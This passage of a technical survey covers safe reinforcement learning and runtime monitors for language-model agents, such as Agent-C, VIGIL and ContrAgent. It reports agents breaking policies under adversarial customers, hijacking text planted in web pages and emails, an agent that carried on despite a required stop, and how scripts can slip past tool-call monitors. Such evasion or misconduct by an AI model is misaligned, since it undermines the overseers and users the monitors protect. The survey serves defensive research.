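The importance-sampling estimate can have high variance. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.6. Over n steps, the average squared importance weight, w², is (0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5)ⁿ = 1.04ⁿ. For runs of 100 steps, this is about 50, so by a common rule of thumb, 18,400 old runs provide only as much information as about 360 runs of the new policy. For 1,000 steps, it is about 10¹⁷, and the estimate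 is useless. If the new policy always chooses the first action, only about one old run in a million matches it for even 20 steps.

Old data are often least informative about the most dangerous actions, because a cautious policy rarely takes them. Learning a model from the data does not solve this problem. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for learned models, in which the error also depends on how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

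Some methods use old data to decide whether a new policy is ready to use. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), which deals with public transport on flexible routes, learns a high-confidence lower bound on a policy's performance from operating data. The operator can adopt the policy only if this bound exceeds the existing baseline.

Testing many policies on the same data also makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. If 100 policies are all slightly over budget and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about five will pass. *SNPL* (2025) therefore narrows the candidates to a shortlist and computes confidence limits that hold for the whole shortlist at once. If no candidate passes, it keeps the baseline policy. Its safety guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly for a finite dataset.

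### Why a learned critic is not a certificate

When there are too many states to solve the equations, reinforcement learning usually uses a critic, a neural network that predicts the value of each state. Training adjusts the network until its predictions roughly satisfy the one-step equation on the training data. If the equation were off by at most e in every state, the predictions would be off by at most e/(1 − γ), or 100e with γ = 0.99. But training reduces the average error on the states in the data, which does not limit the error elsewhere. An agent that uses the critic's predictions to choose actions also tends to favour actions whose risks the critic underestimates.

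The same problem affects critics for the worst margin. In a system without randomness, the worst-margin value satisfies

V(s) = min( m(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

where m(s) is the safety margin and s′ is the state that follows action a. The traditional method solves this equation on a grid. With ten state variables and 50 grid points for each, the grid has about 10¹⁷ points, so researchers often train a network instead.

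Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, correct such a network with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a limit on future ones:

1. Choose n random states for calibration. From each one, run the learned safe policy and record how much the network overestimated the margin, counting an underestimate as 0.
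2. Sort these errors and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Subtract q from every future prediction.

With 99 calibration states and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If a new state comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is at most q with probability at least 95 per cent. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but q will then be large.

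Tabbara and colleagues tested the method in a simulated overtaking task. A basic controller drove the car without avoiding other vehicles, and a learned safe policy took over whenever the corrected margin for the next state was zero or less. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran each for 50 trials with α = 0.06. The basic controller alone crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of trials. With the networks, this rate ranged from 2 to 22 per cent.

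The worst network also had the largest correction, so its safe policy took over earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this put the safe policy in situations that were rare in its training. The correction had changed the distribution of states, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers one random state at a time, not a whole trial, which here could last 200 steps.

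A second test is to run the complete system N times from new starting states and count the failures, k. The probability that a new run is safe then follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. This gives the same limits as the calculation for rare violations. For one failure in 50 trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 9 per cent. An assessor who uses these results to pick the best of five networks should test it again on new runs, because its low failure count may be due to chance.

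Other methods guarantee different things:

- *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to find a threshold for the predicted value. With a chosen confidence, at most a share ε of the states above the threshold are really unsafe. But an agent doesn't visit states at random and may spend most of its time in that share.
- *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a learned model of the system's motion. It checks whether the system will stay safe for a fixed number of steps with a chosen confidence.
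- *ConDR* (2026) avoids statistical limits by constructing a network whose errors are on the safe side, so that the region it marks as unsafe contains the whole of the true one.

A critic can still be useful if a separate test checks the result. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use a critic to select recorded runs for training a robot. They label 200 random runs as within or over budget and use these labels to choose how strict the selection must be. The method has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are over budget. If the test fails at every level of strictness, the method reports that it cannot certify the selection.

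The robots then learned to imitate the selected runs, and their average cost was within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. However, the method certified the data on only four tasks, and the certificate does not cover the resulting policies. A robot that imitates safe runs imperfectly can reach situations that those runs never contained.

### What data can establish about each criterion

If the rule has a time limit, sampling works equally well for both kinds of criterion. The probability of breaking a rule within 1,000 steps is the average of a quantity that is 0 or 1 in each run, so 18,400 runs again estimate it to within 0.01. Without a time limit, the two criteria differ sharply. Consider one agent that never breaks the rule and another that breaks it with a probability of one in a billion at each step:

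| Measure | No risk | Risk of one in a billion per step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Probability of a violation within 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Probability of ever breaking the rule | 0 | 1 |

An assessor who watches either agent for a million steps will almost certainly see no violation. If the risk per step is constant, this record implies that the risk is at most about three in a million. The discounted cost is then at most 0.0003, and the probability of a violation within 1,000 steps is at most 0.003. But even a longer record would leave open whether the probability of ever breaking the rule is 0 or 1.

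The same obstacle affects learning. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples known in advance. That number may depend on the size of the problem and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards but, as mentioned earlier, not for safety properties in general. A simplified version of the proof by Alur and colleagues has three steps:

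1. Take an agent that must repeatedly choose between actions A and B. In one environment, A is perfectly safe and B breaks the rule with a tiny probability h each time. In the other, the risks are reversed.
2. A policy that is nearly optimal in the first environment must, with high probability, eventually use only A. In the second environment, that policy is very likely to break the rule. No policy is therefore nearly optimal in both.
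3. The algorithm has to fix its number of samples without knowing h. If h is small enough, those samples will probably contain no violation in either environment. The algorithm then has no way to tell the environments apart, so it cannot reliably find a good policy in both.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Never delete an unsaved file in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but the same rule without a time limit is not, and neither is "eventually make a backup".

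For every other formula, Yang and colleagues construct two environments that differ only in what happens after a rare transition of probability p. To find a nearly optimal policy in both with a failure probability of at most δ, an algorithm needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough for every environment. In their experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate also rose steeply as p fell.

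Despite these theorems, an algorithm may still learn a safety rule in practice. It may find a perfect policy quickly in a particular environment, but nobody can know from the samples alone that it has done so.

### Ways to obtain a guarantee

A designer can restore the guarantee by limiting the rule to a fixed horizon, but the guarantee then covers nothing after it. An agent could start a clean-up job just before the horizon and delete an unsaved file just after it, without breaking the rule. The guarantee also weakens over longer deployments. If each period of 1,000 steps has a violation probability of at most 0.001, wherever the period starts, then the probability of a violation over 100 such periods is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1.

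Another option is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.001, an assessor who tries an action 3,000 times in the same state can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any particular outcome that has not occurred. If the minimum is one in a billion, the same conclusion takes three billion tries. Alur and colleagues cite algorithms that obtain PAC guarantees from such a minimum, and another that instead requires knowledge of which transitions are possible. The guarantee then depends on an assumption that the samples cannot confirm.

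Some algorithms make no such assumption and report whatever accuracy they reached in the time available. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported error can be as large as 1, in which case the result guarantees nothing.

The remaining option is to discount the rule itself. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of LTL in which "always p" has the value 1 if p never fails and 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, where λ is a discount factor below 1. They prove that there is a PAC algorithm for this logic that doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. However, an optimal policy may need infinite memory if different parts of a formula have different discount factors.

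As with discounted costs, late violations barely affect the value. With λ = 0.99, a run that first breaks the rule at step 1,000 has a value of 0.99996, almost the same as that of a run that never breaks it.

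## How are the criteria enforced while an agent runs?

If a policy is too large to verify, or keeps changing as the agent learns, a designer can have each action checked before it takes effect.

### Shields built from an automaton

To build a shield from a safety automaton, a designer does three things:

1. Form the product of the environment model and the automaton.
2. Compute the controllable safe set of the product.
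3. In each state of that set, allow exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in the set.

If nobody can cancel the file agent's clean-up job, the controllable safe set is {saved, unsaved}. In "saved", the shield allows the agent to wait or edit. In "unsaved", it allows a backup but blocks the clean-up job, because starting it leads to "two steps left". If the agent edits a file and then tries to start the job, the shield can make a backup instead, and the run returns to "saved". A shield that blocked only steps into "violated" would let the job start, and later no safe action would be left.

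The rule holds in every run because each allowed action keeps the agent inside the set, and each state in the set has at least one allowed action. The shield also never interferes with a policy that is guaranteed to keep the rule by itself. Such a policy would not choose a blocked action, because every blocked action may lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee that the rule is kept.

Shields originally corrected the output of finished systems. As Waga and colleagues note, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use them to protect learning agents. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it.

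Liveness properties do not allow the same combination of safety and minimal interference. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) considers a requirement to take some action at least once, such as making a backup. To guarantee this, a shield must force the action at some step k if the agent has not yet taken it. But if the agent would have made the backup at step k + 1 anyway, the shield has interfered unnecessarily.

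Cano Córdoba also extends shields to delayed observations. Suppose a colleague can edit the file at any time, and each edit reaches the shield one step late. A file that was "saved" a moment ago may now be "unsaved", so the shield has to block every deletion. For post-shields, he compares two ways to choose the replacement action. One maximises the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, and the other maximises the delay that the next state can tolerate. In a simulated grid world, both tended to reduce later interventions.

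### Shields for unknown environments

If no model of the environment exists, one can be learned from the agent's runs. Waga and colleagues record the runs as a tree and merge points that appear to behave alike. They compute a shield from the resulting small automaton and repeat the process as the agent gathers more experience.

Merging lets the shield block actions the agent has never tried. If the clean-up job once deleted an unsaved file, the shield can block the job in other situations that the automaton treats as the same. With little data, however, the standard merging algorithm often classified safe actions as unsafe, which prevented the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues therefore require more evidence before merging and allow actions if nothing is known about them.

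In experiments, the learned shield significantly reduced violations during training. It cannot rule them out, because the agent may have to break the rule once before the shield has data to learn from. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends shields based on approximate models to continuous states and actions, where the guarantee is also probabilistic.

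### Filters built from a worst-margin value

For a drone, whose position and speed vary continuously, a designer can use the worst-margin value V instead of a list of safe states. The filter checks the state s′ that the agent's proposed action would lead to:

- If V(s′) > ε, carry out the agent's action.
- Otherwise, carry out the action with the highest V(s′).

Here ε is a small buffer. If the system has no randomness, the safest action never lowers V, because V(s) is at most the highest V(s′) that any action can reach. A run that starts with V ≥ 0 therefore never enters an unsafe state.

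Suppose a drone flies towards a building at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, and its safety margin is its distance from the building minus one metre. At a distance of d metres, V is therefore d − 11. With ε = 0.5 and a check every tenth of a second, the filter lets the drone fly on until it is 12 metres away, because another step would reduce V to 0, which is below ε. The filter then brakes fully, and the drone stops two metres from the building.

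Computing V for the worst disturbance within some limit accounts for wind. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) warn in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that this can make the filter too cautious. They also report that exact grid methods have been practical only for systems with at most six state variables.

### Control barrier functions

A switching filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function produces a more gradual correction. It is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state, and for which every state with h(s) ≥ 0 has some action leading to a next state s′ with

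h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s)

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The filter chooses the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies this condition. After t steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. Unlike a barrier certificate for a fixed policy, h only requires a suitable action to exist in each state.

For the drone, let h be the worst-margin value and α = 0.1, so that h may fall by at most 10 per cent per step. At full speed, h falls by 1 per step, so the drone can fly freely while h is at least 10. At a distance of 20 metres, h is 9 and may fall by only 0.9, so the filter starts to brake gently, at about 0.5 metres per second squared. The switching filter would have started braking 8 metres later. A larger α delays the correction, and with α = 1 the condition is only that h must not become negative.

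### Filters based on expected cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) describes control barrier functions as generally challenging to design and instead uses an expected cumulative cost, which ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate. In the simplest version, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. Let V_c(s) be the expected discounted cost from s if a cautious backup policy takes over. An unsafe state incurs a cost of 1 immediately, so any state with V_c below 1 must be safe.

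The filter works with a learned model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. It has three parts:

1. Before deployment, train the backup policy against an adversary that may choose any behaviour within the model's margin of error.
2. At each step, carry out the action closest to the agent's proposal for which the expected V_c of the next state is at most ξ, even under the worst plausible behaviour.
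3. If chance pushes V_c above ξ, let the backup policy act until V_c is low enough again.

The condition in part 2 limits the risk at the next step. V_c is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so if its average at the next step is at most ξ, the probability that the next state is unsafe is also at most ξ. To extend the guarantee to K steps, Curi and colleagues also assume that V_c falls on average while the backup policy controls the system. They do not claim that the guarantee lasts forever, because a system with unbounded noise will generally leave any bounded safe region eventually.

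Curi and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations of 100 episodes with 1,000 steps each. In the first, an aircraft's pitch angle started at −0.2 radians and had to stay at or below 0. Their filter was the only one of four methods without a violation, and its reward was comparable to the others'. In the second, a running robot had to keep its average speed below a limit. The filter and one other method avoided all violations. Both earned slightly less reward than the methods that exceeded the limit, but the filter earned more than the other safe method.

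The running robot can slow down by doing nothing, but the aircraft needs active control, so the learned backup policy was crucial for the aircraft. A random policy collected data in the first ten episodes, so the filter did not choose those actions. The random policy happened to be safe from the given starting states, but one could not assume this with a real aircraft. Even if the policy stays the same throughout, 100 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent per episode.

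### Why a limit on each decision is not enough

When every useful action carries some risk, an automaton shield may block almost everything. A probabilistic shield allows some risk. Let p(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever breaking the rule from state s, and p(s, a) the lowest achievable probability after taking action a. In the version that Cano Córdoba uses, the shield allows a if

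1 − p(s, a) ≥ λ · (1 − p(s))

With λ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with λ = 0 it allows every action. Some researchers instead require 1 − p(s, a) to exceed a fixed number. This is stricter, but there may be states where no action qualifies, in which case the shield has to fall back on the safest one.

Now suppose the file agent can switch between careful and quick mode at every step. A quick step breaks the rule with probability 0.001, and the agent can be careful from then on, so a shield with λ = 0.999 allows the step. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the shield never intervenes, even if the agent always uses quick mode and therefore breaks the rule within 1,000 steps with probability 0.632.

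Cano Córdoba gives a counterexample that resembles the choice between two storage systems. At each step, the agent can stay on a system that breaks the rule with probability h, or move to one that is safe for ever, where the move itself breaks the rule with probability d. If it stays with probability x each time, then

Pr( violation ) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − d) / (1 − x(1 − h))

Let h = 0.1 and d = 0.01. The safest policy moves at once and has a violation probability of 0.01. A shield with λ = 0.9 allows the agent to stay, because it could still move at the next step. But if the agent stays with probability 0.99 each time, it breaks the rule with probability 0.91. This happens because the shield's calculation at each step assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, even though nothing requires it to.

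*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can arise even in a short run. In its example, an agent makes two decisions, each of which may add an optional risk of 0.1, then faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.19 if the agent takes one optional risk and 0.271 if it takes both. A shield that lets each decision at most double the lowest achievable risk allows both. If the limit for the whole run is 0.2, the shield must allow the second optional risk only when the agent declined the first, so it has to remember the first decision.

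### Can a shield limit the risk of a whole run?

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield, even one that remembers the past, can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

Suppose a coin toss sends the file agent to folder A or folder B. In either folder, it can work carefully, which never breaks the rule, or carelessly, which always does. The owner accepts a violation probability of up to 0.5, so an agent that is careless in only one folder is acceptable, but one that is careless in both is not. When the agent is about to be careless in A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in B. A shield that allows carelessness in both folders lets an agent exceed the limit, while one that blocks it in either folder interferes with an acceptable agent.

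Heck and colleagues propose several compromises, including an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever it did not go. The shield adds up the risk taken along the observed run, weighting each step's risk by the probability of reaching that step, and allows only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the file agent can take 51 quick steps before it must be careful. The limit holds in this case because a run without a violation has only one possible course. In the folder example, however, the optimistic shield allows the agent to be careless in both A and B.

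The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have done the worst possible thing elsewhere. It always keeps the agent within the limit, but in the folder example it never lets the agent be careless. In the experiments, it allowed the same actions as an ordinary automaton shield.

A less cautious option is to decide in advance where to allow the risk, for example by permitting carelessness only in A. Heck and colleagues build such shields from recorded runs. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add the agent's recorded choices one at a time. After each addition, they compute the highest violation probability that any allowed policy could produce, and undo the addition if that probability exceeds the limit. These shields allowed significantly more than the alternatives with a guarantee, but may need many recorded choices.

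The shield can also learn during deployment, provided it changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could start allowing careless actions in A after the agent visits A, or in B after the agent visits B. Each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but the agent would break the rule in every run.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the impossibility by making the agent state its plans. They add a number q to the state, which is the violation probability that the agent may still use. It starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent also chooses a new level q′(s′) for every possible next state. For a single action a, these levels must satisfy

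Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ p(s′)

If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its choices.

The level is never negative, never rises on average, and equals 1 in every unsafe state, since p is 1 there. It therefore works like a barrier certificate with c = 0, and the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most the starting level.

In the folder example, the agent starts with q = 0.5. To be careless in A, it must choose a level of 1 for A and 0 for B before the coin lands. The shield now has the information it previously lacked. In the example with quick mode, a limit of 0.05 again allows 51 quick steps.

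Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with exact values of p, the best policy under this shield is also the best policy that meets the limit. In practice they compute slight overestimates of p, because underestimates could invalidate the guarantee. They tested the shield in six simulated environments, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest, a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, had more than 100,000 states even though the safety model left out the coins, which don't affect collisions.

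The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. In the four grid worlds, they earned the maximum reward of 1 or close to it. Two standard methods for constrained MDPs, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a high reward in every environment. The shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than an unconstrained agent. The delay was much longer when they had to cross a bridge over lava, because the direct route was too risky and they had to find another.

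### Requirements and cost in reward

The methods differ in what the designer must supply:

| Method | Required knowledge | Fallback | Guarantee if the knowledge is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton shield | possible transitions and labels | any allowed action | no violation |
| Worst-margin filter | equations of motion and limits on disturbances | safest action | no violation |
| Control barrier function | equations of motion and a suitable h | closest action that meets the condition | no violation |
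| Confidence-based filter | model with reliable margins of error | learned backup policy | limited risk over K steps |
| Probabilistic shield with a limit per decision | transition probabilities and labels | safest action | none for the whole run |
| Shield with a risk budget | transition probabilities and labels | action that fits the remaining budget | limited risk over the whole run |

The file agent shows what the guarantees can cost. If it can switch modes at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the results are:

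| Enforcement | Expected reward | Probability of ever breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a limit of 0.001 per decision | 182 | 1 |
| Risk budget of 0.05 for the whole run | 135 | 0.05 |
| Automaton shield | 100 | 0 |

The agent earns 135 if it uses its 51 quick steps at the beginning, when discounting reduces the extra reward least. If it instead chose one mode at random for the whole run, with a 5 per cent chance of quick mode, it would have the same violation probability but earn only 104.

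### When the model is wrong

An automaton shield still blocks quick mode if that mode is ten times as risky as expected. But like a proof, it can fail if the model omits a possible transition, such as one through a Windows junction, or if the labels miss a way of deleting files.

A risk budget also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the designer believes that a quick step breaks the rule with probability 0.0001, but the true probability is 0.001. A budget of 0.05 then allows 512 quick steps instead of 51, and the real violation probability is about 0.40. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their assumption of known safety dynamics strong, and suggest learning increasingly accurate but cautious estimates during training. Later work on probabilistic shields includes *ProSh* (2025), which is for model-free reinforcement learning; *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for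 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026); and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by Hamel-De le Court and others.

A small error in the drone's equations of motion can cause a crash. If the drone brakes at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. The switching filter starts to brake 12 metres from the building, so the drone hits it at 2 metres per second. A filter designed for the weaker brakes would have started at 15 metres.

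A learned value function adds its own errors. For example, in Tabbara and colleagues' overtaking task, five networks trained the same way had very different failure rates.

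## How are the criteria applied to agents built on language models?

A filter for a drone starts from the drone's equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for an agent built on a language model. The model receives a goal in plain language, chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) identifies two difficulties: some calls, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, are irreversible, and developers replace the model within months, so a proof about one model is soon out of date.

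The number of possible states is also enormous, because the model's next action can depend on the whole transcript, which contains every prompt, tool call and result so far. Language models read and write tokens, which are word fragments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens. Foster adds that these agents use tools and environments that nobody fully modeled in advance.

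### From a transcript to a finite state machine

Most safety rules depend on only a few facts about the transcript. Baheri and Wei therefore have an engineer choose a short list of yes-or-no facts, called predicates, and define

s = φ(h)

where h is the transcript and s is the list of answers. With k facts there are at most 2ᵏ states, however long the transcript grows. The engineer also sorts the tool calls into a finite number of types. Deleting a file in a protected folder can be one type and deleting a temporary file another.

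The backup rule only requires tracking whether a file's latest edit has a backup and whether the agent has ever deleted the file without one. Suppose the agent edits a report, discusses the layout with the user for twenty pages, makes a backup and deletes the original. The edit changes the state from "saved" to "unsaved", and the backup changes it back to "saved". Neither the discussion nor the deletion changes the state.

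The facts should come from the tools, not from the model's own statements. For example, "has a backup" should become true only when the backup server confirms the copy. A malicious web page might trick the model into writing that it has made a backup, but it would not change the server's reply.

### Rules about tool calls

Several recent systems check rules of this kind while an agent runs. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, has a small language with forms such as "Before", "After" and "Seq" (one call followed by another). A first attempt at the backup rule might be

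Before( delete(file = f₁), True, backup(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂ )

This rule requires a file to be backed up at some point before it is deleted. It therefore accepts the run "edit, back up, edit, delete", even though the backup misses the second edit. The designer can fix this with another feature of the language, which looks up a fact in the tools' own records. Kamath and colleagues use it to check that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card.

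VIGIL, the system that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *VIGIL*, has a form that fits the backup rule directly:

until( edit, back up, delete )

After an edit, this rule forbids deletion until a backup happens. Other rules forbid an action altogether or require one action before or after another. A rule can also require two calls to involve the same value, for example so that the agent validates the same file that a later step uses.

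*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses LTL on finite runs, so the designer can write the backup rule much as it appeared earlier. Each rule is part of a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. It also keeps counters outside the automaton, so a limit on the total number of lost drafts in a run needs only a counter, like the remaining budget in Sauté RL.

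In AgentSpec, an older system, each rule combines a trigger, conditions on the current context and a response such as blocking the call. According to Li and colleagues, AgentSpec evaluates each rule when the agent proposes the triggering action and examines only that action, so it cannot use evidence from elsewhere in the run.

### Deciding whether to block a call

Agent-C, VIGIL and ContrAgent can all intercept a tool call before it takes effect, add it to the record of the run and check whether the extended record breaks a rule. They differ in how they check this.

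Agent-C translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and runs an SMT solver on them, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Agent-C allows the call if at least one continuation of the record would satisfy every rule. In the terms used earlier, it blocks exactly the calls that would complete a bad prefix. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can discard the forbidden call and have the model generate a new one from that point. With a commercial model, it has to prompt the model again. After too many failures, it substitutes a call that only reports an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, assuming that no other process changes the tools' records.

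VIGIL also uses an SMT solver, but it treats the record as complete, so any event missing from the record counts as not having happened. If the record contradicts a rule, the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the offending call.

After each call, ContrAgent checks the run without a solver by rewriting the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy, as in the derivation of the three-state automaton for the backup rule. The time for each check therefore doesn't depend on the length of the run. However, ContrAgent sometimes detects a violation late, because it may not recognise immediately that a complicated formula has become impossible to satisfy.

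None of these systems models how the environment responds, so none can compute the controllable safe set. All three would let the file agent start the clean-up job while its latest edit has no backup, because the backup rule doesn't cover such jobs. The job can then delete the file without a new tool call for the system to intercept. The designer has to anticipate this and forbid the agent to start the job until the edit is backed up.

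### How well the monitors work

The developers of each system ran its tests, so most of the figures below are their own, including most scores for competing systems.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 165 simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer tries to make the agent break the policy. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the shop's policy in 7 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 76 per cent of the adversarial ones. It carried out the customer's harmful goal in 29 per cent of the adversarial tasks. With Agent-C, no model broke a rule on any task.

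A clean record on 34 adversarial tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8 per cent, so the proof is stronger evidence, provided that the formal rules capture the written policy. The tests are more informative about usefulness. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80 per cent of the ordinary shop tasks within the policy, up from 77 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-32B completed 53 per cent with Agent-C, 37 per cent with AgentSpec and 26 per cent without a monitor. But on the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with this model. Qwen3-32B also took 44 per cent longer to do tasks with Agent-C than without it.

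Li and colleagues instead tested whether VIGIL could find violations in recorded runs. The agents in these runs used "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A language model translated each skill's written rules into VIGIL's language, and VIGIL then checked the runs without it. Of the 152 runs, 72 contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
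|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (lists of permitted calls) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The comparison favours VIGIL in two ways. Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the responsible events in the record, and they gave AgentSpec and Progent no memory of earlier events. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL found 298 violations and AgentSpec found 290. VIGIL's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from rules about order and shared values.

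Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from errors in the translation. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single event. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34. In one confirmed case, a skill from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on even though the version check did not give the required result.

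ContrAgent's main test used SOPBench, where agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it or its monitor correctly blocked. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
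| Second language model as guard | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Rules in the prompt prevented most violations here, but they also made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. Their effectiveness also depended on the model. On a weaker version of Gemini, safety fell to 45 per cent with rules in the prompt but stayed at 98 per cent with ContrAgent. Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software, so an independent test would be especially useful.

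### Harm that the facts miss

A monitor can only enforce rules about events it can observe. In one of the three violations VIGIL missed, a script was supposed to put a file into an encrypted archive, and the policy required an integrity check before the original was deleted. The script made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original immediately, but VIGIL recorded only the call to the script. An agent that may run arbitrary scripts can break almost any rule about tool calls in this way unless the monitor also observes what the scripts do.

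The rules may be incomplete even when the record is accurate. Besides the live test, Xiao and colleagues ran their SOPBench contracts on 5,435 recorded violations by 23 models, and the contracts detected 75 per cent of them. Correcting the most influential fact in the records raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining quarter to missing rules.

They also replayed AgentDojo runs in which a web page or email contains text meant to hijack the agent. For GPT-4o, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 48 to 11 per cent. Across all 22 models in the test, 82 per cent of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others made it give the user a harmful answer.

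Another test shows how poorly rules express severity. On a successor to τ-bench, 97 to 99 per cent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A verdict of "violated" does not distinguish this lapse from a refund to the wrong account. Counting this rule reduced the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded without a violation from between 19 and 59 per cent, depending on the domain, to zero.

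### Estimating risk from logs

If useful actions carry some unavoidable risk, the owner needs a limit on the probability of harm. ProbGuard, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold. However, an estimate based on one agent's behaviour may no longer hold after developers replace the agent's language model.

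Baheri and Wei avoid this by calculating the risk for the worst agent that the filter would allow. Their method uses a state-machine criterion to define the unsafe states, which are permanent, and a value-function criterion to limit the probability of reaching one within T tool calls. They assume that the agent can always choose HALT, which ends the run safely and hands control to a person.

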